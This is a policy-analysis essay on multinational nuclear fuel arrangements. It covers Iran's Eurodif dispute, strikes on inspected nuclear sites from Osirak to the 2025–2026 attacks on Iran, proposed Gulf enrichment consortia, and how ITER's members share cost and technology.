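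The reserve holds only three reloads, while the world's reactors buy more than 380 each year. It could help one country through a crisis but could not supply several through a long embargo. Donors wanted it small to avoid disturbing the market.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran's leaders have a particular reason to distrust foreign fuel, which goes back to Iran's share in Eurodif, a company with an enrichment plant in France. France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10 percent share. Iran held this share through Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that was 40 percent Iranian and owned 25 percent of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

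In 1974 the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif enrichment plant, and Iran gained the right to buy 10 percent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, at first had no interest in nuclear power, and Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif began production that year and never delivered any fuel to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

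Iran wanted its loan back with interest, while the French side wanted compensation for the orders Iran had cancelled. Two companies persuaded a Paris court to freeze the money France owed Iran, provisionally nine billion francs. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that a foreign state's immunity from seizure was not absolute but did protect these funds, according to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. The dispute continued for years.

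France agreed in late 1986 to repay $330 million and send the rest to arbitration, and Iran's parliament ratified this in May 1987. *Financial and Banking News* (1987), in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, refers to the newsletter's own report of the agreement on November 3, 1986. Two weeks later, terrorists who said they had acted for Iran shot dead Georges Besse, a former head of Eurodif. Nephew and Clawson connect the French decision with his murder, which may have made France keener to conclude the settlement but cannot have produced the agreement.

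In the settlement at the end of 1991, Iran recovered $1.6 billion. French firms also received compensation, partly from an export insurer. By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and was asking for the uranium it had been due under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif, so it part-owned an enrichment plant but could get no fuel from it.

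Iranian officials say France withheld the uranium under American pressure, and that Iran therefore can never again rely only on foreigners. The French side says that Iran abandoned the contract and that it had lapsed before Iran wanted to revive it. The French account is much stronger for the 1980s, since Iran had cancelled its order. France's refusal in 1991 is harder to judge. France had a legal argument, but Iran was already under Western sanctions, and France would very likely have refused to ship enriched uranium to Tehran even with a valid contract.

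Iran's shares and its billion-dollar loan did not give it control over the uranium. Iran now buys fuel from Russia for its power station at Bushehr and describes its own enrichment plants as a backup. Nephew and Clawson think that Iran's leaders also want to keep the option of a weapon. If they are right, a more generous French government in 1991 would have removed Iran's best argument for enrichment, but Iran might still have pursued it to keep that option.

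### The two-tier complaint

Many developing countries objected to fuel guarantees even though they had no plans to enrich uranium. They saw the guarantees as a first step toward taking away part of their rights under Article IV of the NPT, which would leave a few countries that made fuel and many more that could only buy it. West Germany had resisted similar second-class status in the 1960s. In addition, most plants able to make bomb material were in countries that already had bombs, and those countries had been slow to disarm.

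At the 2010 NPT conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing states, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". Its members held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. The 2005 experts had already partly agreed, writing that a ban on national enrichment plants would change the treaty's basic bargain, and that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if it applied to all states and came with progress on disarmament.

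The suppliers replied that the guarantees were voluntary and did not take away any country's rights. NTI reports that Russia promised countries using its reserve would not have to give up any right, "explicit or implicit". When the IAEA's board approved the agency's fuel bank, the American ambassador said it would protect every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int’l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

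This reply got the reserves approved, but it also meant that countries did not have to give up enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel. A country can build an enrichment plant and still draw on the Russian reserve or the IAEA's bank. Harvey defends this, arguing that the reserves are a safety net for countries that choose not to enrich, and that strict conditions would drive away the countries they are meant to attract. He accepts that the reserves therefore do not constrain a state that wants enrichment for prestige or as a route to weapons.

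John Ritch, the head of the World Nuclear Association, doubted that even the safety net made sense. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained how governments would deny fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. The IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, so it could deliver without asking those governments again. But Ritch was probably right that such a case would be rare.

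Most countries with nuclear power had already decided to buy their fuel. By Rauf's count, 30 countries had nuclear power in 2015. Thirteen had enrichment plants, counting URENCO's three home countries separately, and the other 17 relied on the market. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan had not yet opened, so it cannot be why they chose to buy.

### If states can build centrifuges without help

Fuel guarantees would be more persuasive if suppliers could also keep countries from getting centrifuges. A government without centrifuges would have to accept the fuel or do without nuclear power. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, argued in *International Security* in 2014 that suppliers cannot do this, because even a country with modest industry can build simple centrifuges, good enough for a weapons program, without foreign parts or advice. If so, export controls cannot be the main defense,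 and other governments have to address the reasons a country might want a bomb.

The experts of 2005 had already noted that documents on the early centrifuges had become easier to find, but that designs able to produce steadily at a reasonable cost had not. A newcomer also could not reproduce some twenty years of experience in a few years. A homemade plant would therefore probably make expensive reactor fuel, but the expense would matter very little to a weapons program, however much it mattered to a power company. The plant could also be small. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated that a plant that fuels one big reactor could make material for 20 bombs a year, so a plant one-twentieth the size could make enough for one a year.

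Foreign help was still clearly useful, since Pakistan, Libya and Iran all used the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. Controls that deny such help may therefore still cause delay. But a fuel bargain needs more than delay, because the country has to go without centrifuges for as long as it has reactors.

If Kemp is right, a country's promise not to enrich depends on whether it still prefers to buy fuel, and its rivals have to worry about secret plants as well as declared ones. The additional protocol gives inspectors their best chance of finding a secret plant. The 2005 experts wanted to make the protocol a condition of guaranteed fuel, and Britain's original proposal required it too. But the IAEA left it out of the rules for the Russian reserve, its own bank and the British guarantee because it wanted to win over the skeptics on its board.

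## Has international approval or shared ownership protected a program from attack?

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, IAEA inspectors visited the site, and French technicians were still working there. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. Nobody has attacked a jointly owned enrichment plant, but this is weak evidence that shared ownership protects a plant, because URENCO and Eurodif built theirs in countries that were unlikely to be bombed anyway. A shared plant in the Persian Gulf, which Iran and the United States each proposed in May 2025, would have been a much harder test, but nobody built one.

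### The raid on Osirak

France agreed to supply the reactor in 1975. It was designed to test materials and ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which can be used in a bomb. Israeli officials thought Iraq could divert the fuel or use the reactor to turn natural uranium into plutonium. They pointed out that Iraq had turned down a less enriched French fuel and had bought more natural uranium than a research program seemed to need. Iraq had also considered itself at war with Israel since 1948.

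Israel did not think inspections would help much. The inspectors came only a few times a year, and Iraq could have thrown them out once it had enough material. Critics of the raid replied that French technicians were due to stay for years and would have noticed large amounts of uranium going in and out of the reactor. The two sides disagreed about what Iraq would do later, which could not be settled by inspection reports.

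Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The French presence did not prevent the attack, but it affected which day Israel chose. Israel attacked on a Sunday, expecting the foreign staff to have the day off. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on June 19, 1981, in Resolution 487. The Council called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system, and it said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure that it contained no sanctions. It also held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, but released them within months. Despite the Council's support for Iraq, France never rebuilt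 the reactor.

The raid's effect on Iraq's progress toward a bomb is still disputed. Defenders of the raid note that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *International Security* in 2011 that the effects were mixed. In her account, the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons program where none had existed. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

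Her argument seriously weakens the case for counting Osirak as a success, because the later program was also much harder to detect. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings at the same research center through the 1980s and did not discover the enrichment work. No one can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but Israel's attack replaced a plant that outsiders could monitor with a program hidden from them.

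### The approval Iran once had

Iran's enrichment program began in secret, with designs from A. Q. Khan's network. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran then let inspectors in. Iran had also been working on weapons, in breach of its safeguards obligations. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that American intelligence concluded in 2007 that the organized weapons program had ended in 2003. The IAEA found in 2015 that some related work had continued until 2009.

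Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, even though the plant was under international inspection. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

Iran came closest to multilateral authorization with the nuclear deal of July 2015. It agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep only a small stock of it, and the Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. No state openly attacked Iran's plants while the United States remained in the deal, even though Israel opposed the deal throughout.

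This is probably the best evidence that approval can protect a program. It is hard to know how much the approval itself mattered, though, because attacking a plant is also less urgent when it would need a year to make material for one bomb. The protection did not last long. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, although Davenport notes that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021.

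### Twenty years of consortium proposals

Proposals to make Iran's nuclear program international predate the 2015 deal. In September 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN General Assembly that foreign companies, public or private, could become partners in enrichment in Iran. Iran proposed an international consortium again in 2008. Western governments showed little interest because they opposed any enrichment on Iranian soil, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, from May 2025. In 2023 Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, revived the idea as a regional project in which Iran and its Arab neighbors would enrich uranium together.

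Nephew and Clawson sort the many proposals for Iran into three models:

- **A financial stake.** Iran would pay for a share and receive enriched uranium, but would have no enrichment plant and perhaps no access to the technology. This is roughly what it had in Eurodif.
- **Divided stages.** Each member would do part of the work. Iran has little uranium ore, so it might import some, convert it into the gas that centrifuges need and send the gas abroad for enrichment.
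- **A black-box plant.** The centrifuges would stand in Iran, but foreigners would run them, as at URENCO's American plant.

There would be no centrifuges in Iran under the first two models, so these would do the most to reassure its rivals. They are also the hardest to get Iran to accept. In June 2025, Nephew and Clawson thought Iranian officials would strongly resist any deal that limited Iran to financing enrichment abroad.

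On May 11, 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented the Americans in Oman with a plan under which Iran would have kept enriching uranium at home, at low levels, and supplied Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those partners, and possibly the United States, would have kept staff permanently at the Iranian sites. The plan was close to the existing Iranian program with foreign observers added, and it does not fit any of the three models very well. Mehran Mostafavi, a nuclear expert based in France, told RFE/RL that it could significantly reduce the risk of proliferation, but that the main problem was whether anyone could trust the Iranian government.

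The United States replied on May 31 with its own proposal for a consortium. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) described the terms on June 3, based on accounts from Iranian and European officials. Iran could keep enriching at low levels while the United States helped it obtain power reactors and a group of countries in the region built new enrichment plants. Once Iran began to receive any of the benefits, it would have to stop all enrichment at home.

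### Whose soil

The American text did not give a location for the new plants, but Washington had said they could not be in Iran. Iranian officials insisted that they must be. Araghchi said on June 3, 2025 that Iran did not need anyone's permission to enrich uranium.

Iran objected partly on practical grounds. Natanz and Fordow employed hundreds of scientists, and an Iranian official told Fassihi and colleagues that the government feared the best of them would emigrate if they were out of work while the consortium took shape. The plan also raised the problem of who should go first, a version of which had divided Washington and Moscow in 1946. Iran might have had to shut its plants when the first benefits arrived, possibly years before a shared plant produced any fuel, and it would have had to trust the United States to follow through.

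Omani and Saudi officials had discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. Iran could then say that it was still enriching uranium, and the United States could say that the enrichment was not on Iranian soil. Two Iranian officials said their negotiators would accept an island but would ask for one of Iran's own, such as Kish or Qeshm. That would have undone the compromise by keeping enrichment on Iranian soil, though a plant on Kish would have been far easier to monitor than Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain.

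The consortium also had no pressing commercial purpose. Nephew and Clawson point out that nuclear programs in the region were either too undeveloped to need more fuel or already had suppliers. The URENCO partners, by contrast, had expected to make money. The Gulf consortium would mainly have served to reassure other states, but neither version included Israel, the state that most needed reassurance.

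### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On June 22 the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear site at Isfahan. The United States and Iran were still negotiating over the proposed consortium when the war started, so the proposal did not protect Iran.

The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12. Inspectors had also reported a stockpile that frightened governments besides Israel's. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, according to IAEA figures cited by Davenport. Using the separative work formula and again assuming 0.3 percent tails, I calculate that producing a kilogram at 90 percent from that material takes about 4.5 SWU, compared with 193 from natural uranium. The stock would have yielded about 290 kilograms at 90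 percent, enough for ten bombs.

In this case good inspection may have made an attack more likely, because Iran's rivals could see from the inspectors' figures how little work remained. But the figures did not show what Iran intended. The inspectors had no evidence of a current effort to build a weapon, and American intelligence reported in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

The bombing left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended the IAEA's access to the bombed sites, contrary to its safeguards agreement, though inspectors returned to a research reactor in Tehran that had not been bombed. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Davenport (2026) wrote in June that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably intact but out of reach in underground stores.

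### The offer of February 26, 2026

By February 2026 the United States was asking for more than it had in May 2025. It wanted Iran to dismantle Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its remaining enriched uranium and accept terms that would never expire, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026). Iran refused to send its uranium abroad or give up enrichment permanently, but at talks in Geneva on February 26 it offered to stop enriching for several years.

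Accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. Faucon and colleagues report that Iran proposed reducing enrichment to 1.5 percent. Officials who knew the written offer told the Arms Control Association that Iran wanted to enrich up to 20 percent for research reactors, with as many as 30 cascades of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges. Iran would not accumulate enriched uranium gas and would accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later confirmed that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent stock. None of the published accounts mentions a consortium.

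Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, told reporters on March 3 that the 20 percent level was a way to cut two months off the time Iran would need for a bomb. Davenport could not see how he got that figure, but a rough calculation gives something like it. If each cascade has 170 machines and each machine does 5 SWU a year, 30 cascades do 25,500 SWU a year. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much would take about 5,400 SWU, or eleven weeks, from natural uranium, and about 530 SWU, or roughly a week, from a stock at 20 percent.

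The difference is a little over two months, but only for a country that has about 130 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium stored as gas. Iran had offered not to build up such a stock. The offer was weak mainly because eleven weeks is still a short time and the negotiators did not discuss in detail how to verify the promise. Davenport also thought the offer insufficient as it stood, though she saw it as an opening bid.

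Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors instead. He said the Iranians refused, calling the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport thought the refusal was predictable, because the United States could not have shipped the fuel without a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, and Trump had already abandoned a deal that Iran was complying with. Both explanations could be right, since even a government that wanted the option of building a bomb would have had good reasons to doubt the offer.

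Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported substantial progress, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on March 2. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Trump said on March 4 that without the attack, Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His director of national intelligence told Congress on March 18 that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment program and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. Davenport believes that Trump had probably decided on war before the Geneva talks ended. If so, a better offer on enrichment, with or without partners, would not have prevented the war.

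### The memorandum and the stalemate

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8, 2026, and the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on June 17. The memorandum, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), says that Iran will not procure or develop nuclear weapons and that its enriched uranium stockpile will at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. It does not mention a consortium, and it leaves enrichment to a final deal, which the two governments were to negotiate within 60 days and the Security Council was to endorse in a binding resolution.

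The United States and Iran had moved somewhat closer on enrichment. Trump suggested on June 14 that he would accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, and Iran wanted a shorter suspension, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In her statement on the memorandum, Davenport suggested using the years of suspension to explore regional or multilateral fuel production. She also thought Iran could send its diluted uranium to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. But fighting resumed about two weeks after the memorandum was announced, and the August 17 deadline passed without a deal.

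Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reported that a senior Iranian official said on November 5 that Iran had sent the United States a new nuclear proposal through Qatar, on condition that the United States meet seven demands. The article gives no details of the proposal. Six days later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send its enriched uranium abroad.

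By then the United States was blockading Iran by sea. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reported on November 17 that Trump had held off from further heavy bombing because he doubted it would change the outcome and feared Iranian reprisals against energy plants in the Gulf. Any safety Iran's nuclear sites had that month came from Iran's ability to retaliate.

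Araghchi told a conference in Doha on December 5 that the condition of "no war and no peace" could not continue (Stephen N R, *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’*, 2026). A day later, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted him as saying that the path of diplomacy was not closed and that Iran was also ready for another war.

### Why the Bushehr reactor survived

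Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, has been through both wars with its reactor undamaged. Russia completed the plant, supplies its fuel and has provided many of the people who run it. That makes it the most international part of Iran's nuclear program. The Russian involvement may have protected it, but the reactor's survival alone does not prove it.

Some direct evidence for this comes from June 2025, when President Putin said that Israel's leaders had agreed to ensure the safety of the Russian workers at Bushehr. An Israeli military spokesman announced during the war that Israel had struck the site, but the army withdrew the statement within hours, calling it a mistake.

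The record for 2026 is less clear. On March 18 the IAEA confirmed that a projectile had destroyed a structure 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor the day before (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). On April 4 Iran reported another strike, the fourth incident in a few weeks, in which a fragment killed a guard and the blast affected a building on the site (UN News, 2026). After studying satellite images, the IAEA confirmed on April 6 that strikes had landed close to the plant, one of them 75 meters from the perimeter, but said the plant itself was undamaged (Reuters, 2026).

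Fighting reached the area again in July. An Iranian official said an American projectile hit the perimeter of the Bushehr plant on July 9 (Xinhua's *Perimeter of Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant hit by U.S. projectile*, 2026). The next day, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant (Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable*, 2026). Weapons landed very near the reactor several times in 2026, but there is no confirmed case of anyone aiming at it.

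The presence of Russian staff probably doesn't fully explain why the Bushehr reactor survived, because many of them had left. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* mentions numerous reports of an evacuation in the spring. In July the head of Rosatom said his specialists would not return until their safety was fully guaranteed, according to Kolinichenko's *Гросси оценил действия Росатома на АЭС "Бушер" в Иране* (2026). Press TV's *Russia's Rosatom plans to increase staff at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026) reported that by August Rosatom was planning to have 100 people there by the fall. The reactor survived the months when few Russians were there, though an attacker would still have had to consider Moscow's reaction.

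Two other explanations fit the evidence better. Bushehr has no centrifuges and runs on imported low-enriched fuel, so destroying it would do little to keep Iran from building a bomb. Bombing a working reactor could also contaminate the Gulf, which neighboring countries rely on for drinking water. Iraq did bomb the plant repeatedly between 1984 and 1988, when it was an unfinished German project with no fuel in the reactor. The attacks killed a West German engineer in 1987.

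| Site and attack | Foreign involvement | Fuel in a reactor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osirak, 1981 | French supply and staff, IAEA inspection | No | Destroyed |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | German design, some foreign staff | No | Heavily damaged |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, June 2025 | IAEA inspection | No power reactor | Heavily damaged |
| Bushehr, 2026 | Russian fuel and staff, IAEA inspection | Yes | Strikes nearby, reactor intact |

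Four cases cannot prove much, but all of them had foreign involvement, and only the last had fuel in the reactor. An enrichment plant would be more like Natanz than Bushehr. Its uranium gas is toxic, but an accident there would not spread radioactive material the way a damaged power reactor could, so a consortium's plant would have had to depend on its partners for protection.

### Could the host simply take the plant?

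The main objection to a shared plant in Iran is that Iran could seize it. Nephew and Clawson argue that any enrichment plant on Iranian soil creates a possible path to a weapon, whoever owns or operates it. Even American inspectors might become hostages and human shields if Iran decided to build a bomb.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq detained foreigners and held some of them at strategic sites to deter bombing. It also ordered a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from French and Soviet reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, hoping to finish a weapon before inspectors noticed. Some of it was fuel that France had delivered for Osirak and that had survived the Israeli raid. The war interrupted this work in January 1991.

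Supporters of a consortium reply that partners on site make seizure more visible and riskier for whoever attempts it. They are clearly right about visibility. Iraq was counting on the gap between inspections, and partners who worked in the plant every day would leave no such gap. They would make secret diversion very difficult, and the partners' governments would know within hours if soldiers took over the building.

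How useful that knowledge is depends on the size of the plant. If Iran seized a plant big enough to fuel a large power reactor, it could in theory have material for a first bomb within weeks, and the partners would have little time to agree on a response. If the plant were a twentieth of that size and Iran had only natural uranium to feed it, Iran would need about a year, so a seizure would be alarming but not yet an emergency.

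Nephew and Clawson therefore recommend judging the number and quality of the centrifuges as if Iran already controlled them. This seems sensible, but it removes most of the reason for a consortium. If rivals will accept no more capacity than they would allow in a purely Iranian plant, letting the partners in only helps Iran save face, which is roughly how Nephew and Clawson see the idea.

Black boxes would help less in Iran than in the United States. Iranian engineers have built and run centrifuges for decades, so they would have a better chance than most of operating captured machines. Under Iran's own proposal of May 2025, the plants were already Iran's, so there would have been nothing to hide from its engineers. A surface plant on an island would be a better safeguard, because Iran's rivals could destroy it soon after a seizure. But Iran would have to accept that risk in advance, and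 after the strikes of 2025 and 2026 it would probably want its centrifuges deeper underground.

The argument about cost is the hardest to judge, because nobody built the consortium and Iran never had such partners to lose. Iran's history suggests that it will accept heavy economic losses over matters it regards as sovereign. In 1951 it nationalized its British-run oil industry, and the boycott that followed cut off nearly all its oil exports. In Doha in December 2026, Araghchi called the economic damage from American sanctions "a cost to pay for our sovereignty".

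The proposed partners were also less secure than they looked in May 2025. When the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, Iran's retaliation included targets in the Gulf states. If several hundred Saudi and Emirati engineers had been working at Natanz, Iran might have been more careful, or it might have held them hostage.

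## Why could rivals agree to build ITER together?

Unlike the proposed Gulf consortium, ITER has put rivals to work in the same plant for nearly twenty years. It is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and its seven members are the European Union (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Some members keep nuclear weapons to deter others, and Russia has kept building parts for the reactor throughout its war in Ukraine.

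### Fusion and the bomb

Fusion joins light atoms, whereas ordinary reactors split heavy ones. ITER will fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma would cool if it touched a wall, so ITER will hold it in place with magnetic fields inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine invented in the Soviet Union. Each fusion reaction produces a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. A future power station could turn the neutron's energy into electricity, but ITER will not. Its designers want it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

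A fusion reactor does not require anyone to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so building one does not take a state most of the way to a bomb. Some risk remains because tritium and neutrons both have military uses. Weapons designers add a few grams of tritium to a fission bomb to increase its yield, and a fusion industry would handle tritium by the kilogram. An operator could also surround the plasma with uranium-238, which the neutrons would turn into plutonium.

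At full power ITER would produce about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons a second. If every neutron made an atom of plutonium, ITER would take about 32 hours, or some 285 pulses of 400 seconds each, to make eight kilograms, the amount inspectors treat as enough for a first weapon. That figure is idealized, and ITER contains no uranium. To make plutonium, the operators would have to rebuild its inner wall in front of staff from all seven members. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston concluded in 2012 that fusion plants would pose less proliferation risk than fission plants if inspectors had access, partly because a fusion plant has no legitimate need for uranium, so finding any would be evidence of cheating. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted the same advantage in policing uranium mines.

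### The plan that Britain blocked in 1958

In the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union studied fusion in secret, alongside their work on hydrogen bombs. According to *Fusion Divided* (2024), a history of the period, the three countries released their research on magnetic fusion in 1958, before a United Nations conference in Geneva. They kept inertial fusion research secret. In inertial fusion, lasers or particle beams crush a small pellet of fuel, and the physics is too close to that of a hydrogen bomb.

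That spring the managers of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, drew up a plan with Euratom for a joint study group on fusion. CERN would soon finish its large accelerator and wanted new work for its engineers. The group could have recommended a European fusion center, which appealed to France and Italy because they were behind in the field. Britain, which was ahead, belonged to CERN but not to Euratom. On June 20 Britain and the other CERN members outside Euratom blocked the plan. A week later CERN's council approved a weaker group. It could survey the field but not do research, and Euratom could attend only as an observer. H. L. Verry, a British adviser to CERN, said privately that others might see his side's efforts as "sabotage".

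Britain wanted to keep its lead in a technology that might soon make money, and it also had a military reason. On July 3, six days after the vote, it signed an agreement with the United States that restored the nuclear weapons cooperation Congress had cut off in 1946. *Fusion Divided* emphasizes British fears that sharing too much with Europeans would endanger this privileged position. Some CERN members also did not want fusion to take money from particle physics. And since nobody knew which kind of machine would work, it made sense for several laboratories to try different ones.

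Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, but by about 1970 its atomic energy authority thought closer cooperation was becoming important because the next machines would be very large. Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and later hosted a joint European tokamak at Culham. Scientists had also begun checking results across the Cold War divide. In 1969 a team from Culham took a laser to Moscow, measured the temperature inside a Soviet tokamak and confirmed claims that many Western physicists had doubted.

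### From the Geneva summit to a site in France

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1973 that cooperating on fusion could ease tensions. Scientists on the project that followed, INTOR, met in Vienna a few times a year but never reached detailed design. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev renewed the effort at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement listed fusion last, after topics ranging from nuclear war to televised sports. The ITER Organization (2025) notes that few of the statement's other agreements have been carried out. Fusion suited two leaders who wanted to show they could work together, since neither had to give up anything his military valued.

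The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom began designing ITER in 1988, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. By 1998 the design had become so expensive that Congress refused to keep funding it, and the United States left. The remaining partners cut the planned fusion power from 1,500 to 500 megawatts, which roughly halved the cost. The United States came back in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined, and India followed in December 2005. India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT. The main supplier countries would not sell it reactors until 2008, but they evidently saw little danger in letting it help build ITER.

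The partners found it harder to agree on a site. By the end of 2003 the candidates were Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The European Union, Russia and China supported Cadarache, while Japan, South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho. Many Europeans suspected the United States of punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq. The deadlock lasted until June 28, 2005, when ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache.

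Japan received generous compensation. It would pay for about a tenth of the reactor but get about a fifth of the staff posts, part of Europe's orders for components, and European support for its candidate as the first director-general. Europe also agreed to pay half the cost of a separate set of fusion projects in Japan, and the two sides formalized this arrangement in 2007. This worked because Japan had lost contracts and prestige, most of which the winners could replace. They could not have compensated a state in the same way for a loss of security.

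### What the members pay and receive

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on November 21, 2006. Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives their shares of the cost:

| | Construction | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 45.5 percent | 34 percent |
| Japan and the United States | 9.1 percent each | 13 percent each |
| China, India, Russia and South Korea | 9.1 percent each | 10 percent each |

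Members contribute most of their share of construction in kind rather than in cash. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, has nine sectors, five from Europe and four from South Korea. Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto supplied Europe's last sector, which arrived in the fall of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Before lowering a sector into place, workers fit it with a thermal shield and two superconducting magnets, so a single module can contain parts from three members.

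Ordering all nine vacuum vessel sectors from one factory would have been cheaper, but each government wanted its own companies to learn the work. Six members made superconducting wire for the magnets. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) describes a domestic superconductor industry as the greatest benefit to Russia of taking part.

Members also share much of what they learn. The agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), lets a member own what it invents while building its parts. The member must license the invention to the others free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and on fair commercial terms for fusion power. These licenses continue even if a member leaves. URENCO's black-box plants, by contrast, keep their technology secret. ITER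 members can still charge their partners for older trade secrets, and none has to break its own export control laws.

Article 20 of the ITER agreement limits members to peaceful uses of whatever they receive or develop through ITER, but does not restrict technology they develop independently. The agreement sets up no inspectorate to enforce this. The seven governments, at least four of which had nuclear weapons programs to protect, were willing to rely on each other's promises and on the presence of each other's staff.

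### How the bargain made ITER late

In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to switch the reactor on in 2016. They later moved the switch-on date to 2019 and then to December 2025. In 2024 they postponed the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. Evroux reports that the reactor should be ready to run on deuterium and tritium by 2039.

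The arrangement that persuaded governments to join ITER is partly to blame for its delays. ITER's director-general cannot drop a slow supplier that a member government chose, and can move a task to another member only if those concerned agree. Parts made on different continents also have to fit together to within millimeters. Around 2022, engineers found that the edges of some vessel sectors were out of shape and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields were cracking. The French nuclear regulator would not let the welding begin, and repairs took years. But fusion is difficult, and a single government building the first reactor of this size might also have been late.

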